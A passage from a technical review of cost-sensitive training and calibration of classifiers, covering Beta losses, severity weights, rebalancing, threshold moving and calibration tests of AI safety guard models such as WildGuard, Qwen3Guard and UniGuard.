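The loss that matched the costs was rarely the best and often wasn't competitive. The most reliable choice was α = β = 25, which was among the ten best losses for 53% of the cost distributions. The theory behind this loss doesn't easily explain its success, because the loss concentrates on thresholds around 0.5 and gives almost no weight to the threshold 1/21. It may work because examples with extreme scores have little effect on training, which could keep a network from fitting noise.

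Komisarenko then compared this loss with log loss, focal loss and label smoothing, which replaces the labels 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values. It usually led to lower costs than the best of the three, especially when the two kinds of error were about equally costly, but it could do worse when they weren't. On chest X-rays, for example, its costs were 3% higher than the best alternative's when the distribution of cost ratios was centred on 9 to 1.

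Komisarenko and Kull report in their abstract that Beta losses also improved conventional measures such as accuracy. After temperature scaling, the loss with α = β = 25 had the highest average accuracy on seven of nine datasets, three of them medical, and the lowest log loss on six. But on the chest X-rays its log loss was the highest of the four methods (0.99, against 0.68 for focal loss). With only nine datasets, its advantage in accuracy and log loss was statistically significant over training with ordinary log loss but not over the other two methods.

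Komisarenko advises training with large, nearly equal values of α and β and then applying temperature scaling, except when costs are extremely unequal. A ratio of 20 to 1 may well be that unequal. Temperature scaling typically most improved the networks trained with beta losses and log loss, the two strictly proper options in the comparison, so even these networks' original scores were some way from true probabilities.

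### Costs in evaluation and recalibration

Developers can also use costs to evaluate a finished classifier, and a loss used only for evaluation doesn't need a useful slope. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* uses the threshold mixture to derive a version of log loss that averages the cost of errors over a bounded range of conditions. It argues that the two bounds are easier to choose than the settings of a Beta distribution. It also points out that a classifier needs to be calibrated only within the range of thresholds that might apply.

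For the developer with a cost ratio between 10 and 50, this would mean setting v to zero outside the range from 2% to 9%. The measure would then no longer be strictly proper. A classifier could give a score of 0.5 to every request with more than a 9% chance of harm without being penalized, so a good result would not show whether its scores above 9% were reliable.

*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) studies a measure for choosing among saved versions of a classifier. With three or more classes, squared error can rank a wrong verdict above a right one. For example, a forecast of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 scores 0.520 when the second class is correct, which is better than some forecasts that pick the right class. Adding a fixed penalty for wrong verdicts prevents this. Ahmadian derives the threshold the penalty must exceed, and shows that an earlier proposed penalty was four times this threshold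 for three classes and about twice the threshold for twenty. The penalised score remains strictly proper if a fixed rule breaks ties. In the experiments, larger penalties tended to select better models on tasks with ten classes, but the effect wasn't distinguishable from noise.

The result illustrates the difference between adding a penalty to a loss and multiplying the loss by a penalty, though it isn't about unequal costs, and with only two classes squared error never ranks a wrong verdict above a right one. With two classes, adding a fixed penalty for wrong verdicts adds a spike to v at 0.5, so the true probability still minimises the loss. Multiplying log loss by a penalty that depends on the verdict, as Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates did, gives a wide range of probabilities the same score.

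A developer could add a spike at 1/21 in the same way. They would start with ordinary log loss, then add a penalty of 20 units for each harmful request that scores below 1/21 and 1 unit for each benign request that scores above it, with both penalties multiplied by the same constant. The penalties would have no slope to guide training, but the total loss would be strictly proper and would favour versions of the classifier that make good decisions at the chatbot's threshold.

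Recalibration can also account for some errors being worse than others. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* replaces ECE with a measure that weights scores that are too high differently from scores that are too low. In its example, a cancer test sorts 100 patients into five levels of risk, and the average gap between predicted and actual rates is 0.0675. If underestimating risk counts five times as much as overestimating it, the measure rises to 0.1275, mainly because of ten patients with a predicted risk of 45% and an actual rate of 60%.

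Perfectly calibrated scores would still receive a penalty of zero on this measure, but the paper's main method, MetaCal, deliberately departs from its best estimate. It retrains the classifier on many random resamples of the data to get a range of estimates for each case, chooses the estimate with the lowest expected penalty, and trains a final model to predict the chosen values. When underestimates are penalised twenty times as heavily as overestimates, the chosen value is roughly the 95th percentile of the estimates. If the estimates for the burglar-alarm request centred on 5% but one in twenty was above 9%, MetaCal would report about 9%.

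In tests on public datasets, MetaCal reduced the cost of miscalibration more consistently than cost-aware versions of Platt and temperature scaling. It shifts its output upward, as a severity weight does, but the shift depends on how much the estimates disagree and should shrink as the training set grows. The output is still a cautious upper estimate rather than a probability, so an overseer who compared it with a threshold of 1/21 would count some of the severity twice whenever the estimates disagreed.

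## Controlled experiments with weighted training

In theory, a severity weight of 20 raises the burglar-alarm request's score from 0.05 to 0.51, and the inverse formula restores the original score. Most of the experiments that vary a weight and measure the result come from medicine, with a few from robotics. Medicine is a fairly close parallel to safety classification because many diseases are rare, missing one can be far worse than a false alarm, and doctors want to read a score as a patient's risk.

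### How far the scores move

Caplin and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, about 1.3% of which were labeled as pneumonia. The weights for the two classes summed to 1, and positive cases received 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99, equivalent to severity weights of 1, 9 and 99. In theory, an X-ray with a 1.3% chance of showing pneumonia should score 0.013, 0.11 or 0.57, respectively.

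The researchers sorted the scores into ten equal groups and compared each group's average score with its actual rate of pneumonia. Only the unweighted scores matched the rates without correction. The other two sets lay close to the curves that the formula predicts for weights of 9 and 99, and they also matched the rates once the formula's inverse was applied. The researchers plotted these results but didn't report a calibration error, so it's hard to say how large the remaining gaps were.

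To get these scores, the researchers trained 400 networks for each weight and gave every image the average score of 80 that hadn't trained on it. Averaging reduces overconfidence, and they think this probably explains why the corrected scores were so well calibrated. A safety classifier that screens every message usually has to be one model, because running 80 would take 80 times as much compute. Suppose a single network trained with a weight of 20 gives log-odds that are all 1.5 times what they should be. The inverse would then give a 0.5% chance of harm when the true chance is 1%, and 36% when it is 20%. Unlike the inverse, Platt scaling could correct this exaggeration.

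Developers of clinical risk models often rebalance the training data instead of changing the loss. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier simulation studies of this practice. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that logistic regression strongly overestimated the risk of the rarer outcome after rebalancing, and that moving the threshold could raise sensitivity just as much. Carriero and colleagues extended the simulations to several machine-learning methods and found that models trained on the original data were always at least as well calibrated as those trained on rebalanced data.

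Andersen and colleagues then turned to real data from ten clinical problems, covering 605,842 patients. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain those models, changing only the class balance. Each model was fitted to the original data and to three rebalanced versions with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. One version duplicated positive cases, another deleted negative ones, and the third used SMOTE, which creates artificial positive cases by interpolating between real ones.

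Balancing the classes to equal numbers has the effect of weighting the positive cases, and the weight varies greatly with how rare they are. In the data on deaths within 48 hours in intensive care, 4.6% of cases were positive, so the equivalent weight is 21, about the same as in the burglar-alarm example. The weight is 53 for low blood sugar in intensive care, where 1.85% of cases were positive, and less than 2 for a well-known diabetes dataset in which 35% of the women had the disease.

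Rebalancing raised the average squared error by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. That increase is about as large as the total error of a forecaster who gave every patient the base rate, a 4.6% risk of death, which would be 0.044.

Carriero and colleagues also found that standard recalibration couldn't fully repair the damage. This is consistent with the exact inverse, which applies only when rebalancing changes nothing but the base rate. SMOTE adds synthetic patients, and duplicating cases makes it easier for a model to memorise them. Balancing the blood-sugar data by deletion means discarding about 98% of the negative cases. Weighting the loss keeps all the real cases and adds no synthetic ones, so its effects may be easier to reverse.

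### Do weights help a classifier learn?

If weighting only shifts the classifier's scores, a developer can correct them after training, but no correction to the scores can restore a lost ability to distinguish harmful cases from benign ones. The usual measure of this ability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

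In the ten clinical problems, rebalancing worsened calibration without improving ranking. AUROC typically fell slightly, by 0.002 with duplication, 0.004 with deletion and 0.01 with SMOTE, though the change with deletion was not distinguishable from chance.

In a later study of the same X-rays, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, asked whether training with a given weight is the best way to do well on the loss with that weight. They trained networks with weights of 2.3, 9 and 99, again averaging many networks, and evaluated each set of scores on all three weighted losses. Before each evaluation, they converted the scores to the ones that would be best for that loss. Any remaining difference therefore reflects what the networks had learned about the images. The losses below are multiplied by 100:

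| Weight in the evaluation | Trained with 2.3 | Trained with 9 | Trained with 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

Training with the smallest weight gave the lowest loss in every row, even when the evaluation weighted pneumonia 99 times as heavily. The differences are statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the largest in any row is only 0.4%. On this evidence, weighting did not improve learning and harmed it very little.

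Autor and colleagues found larger differences. They compared two ways of applying a 99-to-1 weight: during training, or afterwards by applying the formula to an unweighted network's probabilities. They evaluated both on the weighted loss, which should favour the networks trained to minimise it:

| Class given the weight | Weighted in training | Weighted afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
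| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Infiltration (dense areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cats, among 10 kinds of photograph | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees, among 100 kinds | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

The experiment compared five networks trained with weighting and five trained without it. For every class except infiltration, the worst unweighted network beat the best weighted one. The effect on final classifications was smaller. The score for their value rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but didn't change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

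The gap was 7% for pneumonia here, but less than half a percent in the earlier experiment. The researchers suggest that the harm grows with the complexity of the task, and these networks had to choose between many classes instead of two. Another possible reason is that the researchers evaluated individual networks without recalibrating them. If weighted training made the networks more overconfident, their loss would rise even if they had learned just as much, and recalibration could fix that. The 7% is therefore an upper limit on how much weighting harmed learning, and the true figure may be much lower.

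The pneumonia result is also relevant to rare harms. In Autor and colleagues' theory, a large weight could improve learning among cases with a very low probability. Only 0.3% of their training images showed pneumonia, so many cases should have been in that range, yet weighting still made the results worse. This removes one reason to expect a benefit from weighting, but it doesn't settle the question for guard models, which start from a language model that already encodes a lot of information about harmful requests.

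In the same experiments, scores from unweighted training with no later adjustment for the weights did significantly worse on the weighted loss than scores from weighted training.

### Weighting compared with a moved threshold

A developer who wants to catch more severe harms can weight the loss or lower the threshold. The most extensive comparison concerns boosting, which builds a classifier from many weak ones, each focusing on the examples the previous ones got wrong. *Cost-sensitive boosting algorithms* (Nikolaou, Edakunni and colleagues, 2016) compared 15 versions of AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, that researchers had designed for unequal costs. It tested them on 18 datasets with 21 cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and repeated each test 30 times.

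One version trains AdaBoost without costs and then moves the threshold. This worked well only when the two costs were similar. Once one error was more than about twice as bad as the other, some of the alternatives did better. The researchers then set aside a third of the training data for Platt scaling. In a detailed comparison with the uncalibrated version and two versions that put costs into training, the calibrated version came first or tied for first on nearly every dataset and at nearly every cost ratio.

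After calibration, two other versions of AdaBoost that use costs in training did as well as the moved threshold. One of them at first seemed slightly better, but it combined 100 weak classifiers while the others typically used about 40. When the researchers gave all three methods the same number of weak classifiers, none was clearly best. They recommend plain AdaBoost with calibration and a moved threshold, partly because it doesn't need retraining when the costs change.

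Calibration matters here because AdaBoost distorts its scores even without weights. If all of a classifier's scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8, a threshold of 1/21 blocks everything. If an overconfident guard model gave 0.001 to requests with a 5% chance of harm, the same threshold would allow them all. In both cases, weighted training might look better than moving the threshold only because the scores were uncalibrated.

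Calibration requires setting aside data that then can't be used to train the classifier. When both errors were equally bad, the calibrated version did slightly worse on average. Its advantage was clearest on the larger datasets. The researchers also gave every dataset equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so these tests provide little evidence about calibrating on the handful of harmful examples that a safety team may have.

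### How much would a moved threshold have done for the robots?

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* appears to show a large benefit from severity weights. A classifier reads a simulated robot's sensors and predicts whether the robot will fail within about five seconds. Straying from the path has a cost of 1 and passing too close to an obstacle has a cost of 5. The fixed scheme gives these failures training weights of 3 and 11, and normal driving a weight of 1. The adaptive scheme raises these weights in riskier conditions, including when the sensors are unreliable. For logistic regression, the simplest model tested, the results were:

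| Method | Severe failures caught | False-alarm rate | Cost of missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for class balance only | 0.851 | 0.143 | 1,940 |
| Moved threshold | 0.918 | 0.237 | 1,044 |
| Fixed severity weights | 0.985 | 0.333 | 313 |
| Adaptive severity weights | 0.998 | 0.499 | 82 |

Every improvement in this table comes with more false alarms. The false-alarm rate is 0.333 with fixed weights but only 0.237 with the moved threshold, so the comparison doesn't show what the moved threshold would have caught at the higher rate.

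The first two rows allow a rough estimate of what moving the threshold alone could achieve, assuming that they describe the same classifier with two thresholds. Moving the threshold caught another 6.7% of severe failures and raised the false-alarm rate by 9.4 percentage points. If both kept rising in that ratio, the classifier would catch 98.6% of severe failures at a false-alarm rate of 0.333, slightly more than with severity weights. But lowering a threshold further usually catches fewer additional failures per false alarm, so 98.6% is close to the best possible case. If the scores for severe failures and normal driving each follow a bell curve, the estimate is about 95%. Moving the threshold would then have achieved roughly three quarters of the improvement from 85.1% to 98.5%.

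A plausible reason for the rest is that the classifier predicts failures of any kind, so without severity weights it ranks a likely detour above a somewhat less likely near-miss. Severity weights move the near-misses up, which no threshold on the probability of failure could do, so catching them takes fewer false alarms. The ranking of failures as a whole gets worse in exchange, and AUROC for all failures did fall, from 0.943 to 0.934. A classifier with separate scores for detours and near-misses would let the developer prioritize near-misses and still know how likely each was. For the same reason, a safety team that cares most about weapons should probably measure and threshold a separate weapons score instead of weighting weapons more heavily within a general harm score.

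The benefit also depended on the model. Severity weights raised the share of severe failures caught from 99.4% to 99.9% for a random forest, and from 99.8% to 100% for boosted trees. This fits the argument that simple models gain most from weighted training.

The paper compares the adaptive scheme fairly with the fixed one, using thresholds chosen on separate episodes to give both a false-alarm rate of about 0.333. At those thresholds, the adaptive scheme caught 98.6% of severe failures and the fixed scheme caught 98.4%, so nearly all of the adaptive scheme's apparent advantage had come from raising more alarms. In a second simulation that included collisions, the adaptive scheme caught 98.4% of the collisions but raised false alarms in 79.9% of normal driving.

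The test set understates how many more false alarms the weights would cause in use, because it contains too few periods of normal driving. The simulation produced about 271,000 such periods, but only 30,000 were used for training and testing. At the original proportions, each of the five test runs would contain about 54,000 normal periods. Fixed severity weights would then cause about 10,300 more false alarms than the class-balanced version and prevent missed failures with a total severity of 1,627. That is worthwhile only if straying from the path is at least six times as bad as a false alarm. On the reduced test set, the weights cause only 1,140 extra false alarms and seem worthwhile even if a false alarm is somewhat worse than straying from the path. Safety teams often enrich their test sets with harmful examples, and they would also underestimate false alarms if they judged a weight on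 those sets without restoring the real base rate.

### Worse calibration but better abstention

A classifier can also pass uncertain cases to a person. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, studied this for 25 conditions in intensive care, using a network that combines health records with chest X-rays. Their system abstains when entropy is high, which for a yes-or-no prediction means the score is close to 0.5. They measured AUROC on the remaining cases over a range of abstention levels and called the result selective AUROC.

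They also trained a version with more weight on positive cases of rare conditions. Average ECE rose from 2.08 to 4.88 percentage points, as one would expect. But selective AUROC improved from 0.705 to 0.764, while ordinary AUROC barely changed (0.739 and 0.742). It seems odd that less accurate probabilities should make a system better at choosing which cases to hand over.

The choice of 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty could explain it. Consider three made-up groups of 1,000 patients, and a system that refers one third of all patients to a doctor:

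| Group | True probability | Unweighted score | Score with a weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Without weights, group C is closest to 0.5, so the system refers group C, the patients most likely to be ill. That leaves groups A and B, which are hard to tell apart, and AUROC among them is 0.67. With a weight of 20, group B is closest to 0.5, so the system refers group B and keeps A and C. These are much easier to separate, and AUROC rises to 0.80, while ECE rises from zero to 0.38. The weighted classifier has no more information about the patients, and AUROC over all 3,000 is 0.83 in both cases.

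Calibrated scores can give the same improvement without weights. If missing an illness is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the doubtful cases are those with a predicted probability near 1/21, not 0.5. A system that referred the patients closest to that threshold would also choose group B. Likewise, a safety team that sends "uncertain" requests to reviewers should centre the review band on its blocking threshold.

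Lechuga López and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the improvement is uncertain. Selective AUROC varied widely, with a spread of 0.136 before weighting and 0.098 after. They describe the gains across their three network designs as small, dependent on the condition and rarely statistically significant.

They also report that weighting reduced calibration error for the "positive class". They computed this measure only on patients who turned out to have the condition, so the reduction does not show that the probabilities became better calibrated. Suppose 8% of patients have a condition and a classifier gives everyone a score of 0.08. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its positive-class error is 92 points because it gives the wrong answer a 92% probability for every patient who has the condition. Its error among the other patients is 8 points.

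The study's results fit this pattern. For one condition, the model that used only health records had an overall ECE of 0.58, with 91.64 for patients who had the condition and 6.89 for those who didn't. A nearly calibrated classifier that can't identify the few positive patients would produce the same numbers, though the researchers call errors of this kind severe miscalibration. Any weight that raises all the scores will reduce the positive-class error, whether or not it improves calibration. A safety team that measured calibration only on confirmed attacks would be misled in the same way.

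### When the weight fades during training

The X-ray experiments showed the full predicted shift, but Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights lost their influence on networks' decisions over long training. The difference may come from when training stopped. Caplin and colleagues used the loss on separate validation images to decide when to stop, and Autor and colleagues got their best results within the first ten passes through the data. Pneumonia is also hard to see on an X-ray, so the networks probably hadn't fitted every training label by then.

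A model with two training examples shows how the effect can fade. Put a harmful example at x = 1 and a benign one at x = −1, and let the model's log-odds be ax + b. Without a weight, b is zero and a case halfway between the examples scores 0.5. Now give the harmful example a weight of 20. A steeper line always fits these two examples better, so a keeps growing as training continues. For each value of a, the b with the lowest weighted loss gives these results:

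| Steepness a | Log-odds at the midpoint (b) | Score at the midpoint | Where the score crosses 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.95 | Nowhere |
| 1 | 2.22 | 0.90 | x = −2.22 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 0.86 | x = −0.89 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 0.82 | x = −0.30 |
| 30 | 1.50 | 0.82 | x = −0.05 |

At the start, the model does not separate the examples, and the weight produces its full shift of ln 20, or 3.00. When a is 1, the model still labels both examples harmful. When a reaches 30, the boundary is almost exactly where it would have been without the weight, so the weight changes the classification of very few new cases. This agrees with Byrd and Lipton's observation.

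The score at the midpoint, by contrast, keeps half of the original shift no matter how long training lasts. The inverse always subtracts 3.00 from the log-odds, which would turn the final score of 0.82 into 0.18, although the unweighted model gives 0.5. The formula is correct for a classifier whose scores match the frequency of harm among cases it can't tell apart, but this model has memorised its two examples, and its scores for anything between them depend on how the line happens to connect them.

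A real network could keep any fraction of the shift. Suppose it keeps half for the burglar-alarm request, which then scores 0.19 instead of 0.51. Someone who applied the inverse would get 1.2%, well below the threshold of 4.8%, and would let through a request that should be blocked given the costs. The inverse underestimates the risk here because it removes the full shift when the network kept only half.

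In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, L2 regularisation preserved some of the weights' effect. In the two-example model, it would stop the line from becoming ever steeper, so the boundary would stay further from the middle. The shift might still be smaller than the full 3.00, and the inverse could still overcorrect.

The effect of loss weighting can fade in small models too. A linear probe that reads several thousand activations can usually fit a few thousand training examples perfectly. Whether the effect then fades depends on how strong the regularisation is and when training stops. An early checkpoint of a probe and a much later one could therefore need different corrections, even with the same recorded loss weight.

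A developer can use Platt scaling to check for fading. If the fitted scale is near 1, an intercept near zero instead of −3.00 means a weight of 20 has lost most of its effect. A sample with only a few dozen harmful cases will give a rough estimate, but one still precise enough to distinguish a shift of 3 from no shift.

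## Calibration tests of safety classifiers

Most tests of guard models' calibration compare a finished model's scores with labels. They show how far the scores are from true probabilities, and whether a correction fitted on one kind of text still works on another. A developer who plans to train with a severity weight and remove its effect afterwards needs to know both. But these tests can't separate the effect of a severity weight from the effects of the rest of training.

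### Nine guard models in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets in 2024. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The highest average was about 28% on each task. The main fault was overconfidence. Several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90% and were wrong much more often than that implies.

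The averages hide large differences between datasets. Meta's Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on a set of prompts from OpenAI and 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing chatbots' defences. Its ECE also depended on which chatbot had written the text. On replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training), it was 10.5% for replies written by Llama 2 and 49.4% for replies written by a model called Solar.

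The ECE of 34.9% mentioned earlier was WildGuard's on the jailbreak prompts themselves, where its F1 was 92.8%. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) That F1 means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. So if the two figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21 points of the ECE came from WildGuard being less confident than its accuracy warranted. Any correction that lowered its confidence would have made this underconfidence worse.

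### Correcting the scores without retraining

Liu and colleagues tried several corrections. For temperature scaling, they chose each model's temperature on XSTest, a small dataset that includes many safe prompts that sound dangerous, and applied it to all the other datasets. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It gives the guard model a blank message and then divides the probability of each verdict on a real message by the probability of that verdict on the blank one. Here are some of the average ECEs, in per cent:

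| Guard model | Task | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| WildGuard | Prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard | Responses | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Responses | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | Responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Temperature scaling never reduced a model's average ECE by more than 3.3 points, and it worsened MD-Judge's calibration. Contextual calibration helped five of the six models tested on prompts but raised the ECE of seven of the nine tested on responses.

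Contextual calibration can act like a severity weight. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so once the corrected probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the method multiplies the odds of harm by 199 for every other prompt. This cut WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's prompts, many of which are harmless. The method assumes a blank prompt is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and there is no reason to expect real traffic to be evenly split. A developer who used it to undo a severity weight would probably remove the wrong amount.

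### Newer guard models

Some guard models from 2026 are much better calibrated. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, presents ResponseGuard, which reads text and images and gives a harm score without writing anything. Its ECE was 4.3%, and a single temperature reduced this to 1.5%. (If Na fitted the temperature on the test cases, 1.5% is a best case.)

ResponseGuard was overconfident on both text and images, an error that temperature scaling can correct. On text, its average confidence was 89.5% and its accuracy was 84.7%, a gap of 4.8 points. On images, its average confidence was 83.5% and its accuracy was 79.9%, a gap of 3.6 points.

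Na compared ResponseGuard with a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Of the reasoning model's scores, 99.8% were at 0 or 1, presumably because the reasoning had already determined the verdict. Neither temperature scaling nor the inverse correction for a severity weight can spread out such scores. When Na allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless cases, the model kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases that it catches. Two runs on the same text agreed 97.5% of the time, so generating the reasoning many times and counting the verdicts would probably still give mostly probabilities near 0 or 1.

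*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how probable the text would be if its label were "unsafe" and if its label were "safe", then turns the ratio into a score. Most guard models instead predict the label from the text. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE over seven test sets was 8.75%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 10.9% for WildGuard and 13.8% for the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models. The researchers also had LLaDA-Guard predict the label directly, which lowered its F1, but they didn't report that version's calibration. The lower ECE might therefore come from the underlying language model or the training data rather than from the scoring method.

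LLaDA-Guard's score is computed as if half of all texts were unsafe, as in its balanced training data. In traffic where 1% of texts are unsafe, a score of 0.9 would mean only about an 8% chance of harm. A developer who knows this base rate can convert the score with the same formula that undoes a severity weight of 99.

Measured calibration also depends on how researchers handle doubtful cases. Lek and colleagues tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on some of the same datasets that Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used in *UNIGUARD*. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real chatbot prompts, Lek's team found an ECE of 15.5%, and Pham's team found 6.3%. On OpenAI's prompts, the figures were 28.8% and 4.5%.

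A likely reason for the gap is that Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Lek and colleagues used its strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, while Pham and colleagues may have counted them as safe. Counting controversial texts as unsafe raises harm scores, as a severity weight does. If this explains the gap, the choice of how to count these texts changed ECE far more than temperature scaling did in Liu and colleagues' tests.

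### Predicting how a reply will end

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an unfinished reply will turn out to be harmful. The researchers had the chatbot write 16 continuations of each unfinished reply and had a judge model label each continuation. They then trained ProbGuard with log loss to predict the share labelled unsafe. With only 16 samples, that share is noisy, but on average it equals the true probability of an unsafe label, so expected log loss is still lowest when ProbGuard reports that probability.

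Across nine combinations of chatbot and dataset, ProbGuard's average ECE was 71.9% lower than the best competitor's. In one combination, the competitor ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE (9.4% against 9.9%). The size of the average gap isn't surprising, because most of the competing models were built to judge text, not to predict what a chatbot would write next.

The judge model's errors limit how well ProbGuard can learn to estimate rare harms. On one labelled dataset, the judge caught 94.4% of unsafe replies but also labelled 5.8% of safe ones unsafe. Suppose 1% of the possible continuations of a reply are harmful. At those error rates, the judge would label about 6.7% of all the continuations unsafe, and a ProbGuard that had learned its target perfectly would output 6.7%. A filter with a threshold of 1/21 (about 4.8%) would then stop a reply it should let through. ProbGuard would still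 look perfectly calibrated in any test that used the same judge.

### Recalibration on unfamiliar text

Anyone who fits a correction on one dataset assumes that later inputs will resemble it. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard alongside several models that return a decision score instead of writing an answer. Qwen3Guard's ECE was 8.5% on one set of prompts, 27.7% on another, and 47.4% on a set that tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads.

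Yet Qwen3Guard ranked the prompt-injection cases, half of which were attacks, almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.968. It evidently gave low scores to nearly everything, but slightly higher ones to the attacks. Temperature scaling can't correct this, for the same reason it can't undo a severity weight. A much lower threshold or Platt scaling would probably work well, but only for a developer with labelled examples of prompt injection.

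Even a fairly small set of matching examples can improve calibration a lot. A logistic regression trained on 2,000 cases from the prompt-injection dataset had an ECE of 8.7% on the rest. But matching data doesn't guarantee calibration. Messoudi and Mansar fine-tuned another model on examples from all six of their datasets, and its ECE fell from 22.5% to 2.4% on prompt injection but only from 12.1% to 11.9% on the first set of prompts.

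Sometimes a developer can't label real traffic because privacy rules forbid anyone to read it. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to estimate the probability that a guard model's verdict is correct. They used 13 datasets, each time training on 12 and testing on the one left out. The ECE of these estimates was between 21% and 35%.

The estimates' ranking of verdicts was more reliable. About a third of Qwen3Guard's verdicts were wrong in these tests. By accepting only those with the highest estimates, the researchers could keep about 36% of all verdicts with an error rate of 10%. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the estimates to decide which verdicts need a second check, and warn against reading them as the guard model's accuracy in use. The same caution may apply to severity-weighted scores on unfamiliar text, because the inverse can't correct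 errors caused by a change in the inputs.

### UniGuard's asymmetric penalty

Pham and colleagues' guard model, UniGuard, is the closest of these to a model trained with errors weighted unequally. They presented each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including a prompt, a conversation and a record of an AI agent's actions. They also added a penalty on confidence to the usual log loss. For each text, the penalty compares the model's confidence in its verdict with the average probability it gives to the correct label when the same case appears in other formats. If the confidence is more than 0.05 above that average, the penalty is 0.2 times the square of the excess beyond the 0.05 margin. If the confidence is more than 0.05 below the average, the penalty is 0.1 times the square of the shortfall beyond the margin.

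UniGuard had an ECE of 7.9%, 10.0% and 5.9% on three benchmarks with agent records or safety policies unlike those in its training data. Without the penalty, ECE rose by 18.5, 28.1 and 19.4 percentage points, while F1 hardly changed.

Pham and colleagues penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence because a person or a stronger model can check uncertain verdicts, while a system may act on confident ones immediately. The penalty is the same for overconfident "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, so it does not weight errors by severity, and a missed attack counts no more than a wrongly refused user.

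The two kinds of asymmetry also move scores in different directions. Suppose the model can't tell two equally common groups of texts apart, and the correct label gets an average probability of 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. With equal factors, the penalty on its own would be lowest at a confidence of 0.75. With UniGuard's factors, it is lowest at 0.72. The harm scores are then:

| Verdict | Equal factors | UniGuard's factors | Equal factors, then a severity weight of 2 |
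|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Unsafe | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

UniGuard's penalty pulls both scores slightly towards 0.5, whereas a severity weight raises both.

It isn't known whether the asymmetry helped. Pham and colleagues' ablation set both factors to zero, which removes the whole penalty, and none of their comparisons used equal nonzero factors. Most of the benefit may come from tying confidence to how well the model handles the same case in other formats. Testing a version with both factors set to 0.15 would show how much the asymmetry adds.

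Without the penalty, the average ECE on the three benchmarks was 30.0%. Training with the penalty reduced it to 7.9%. Corrections made after training reduced it less. Temperature scaling brought it to 18.5%, and Thermometer, which trains a second model to choose the temperature, brought it to 10.3%. In this comparison, training for calibration across formats carried over to new formats better than a correction fitted afterwards.

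The penalty also made a confidence threshold work more consistently on new data. Pham and colleagues chose a threshold that would accept at least 80% of verdicts on their development data and send the rest for review. On the three new benchmarks, UniGuard accepted 73% to 78% of its verdicts with the penalty, but only 34% to 42% without it. The verdicts accepted without the penalty had a higher F1, but there were only about half as many, so this doesn't show which version's confidence scores rank its verdicts better.

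### How a low ECE can hide missed harms

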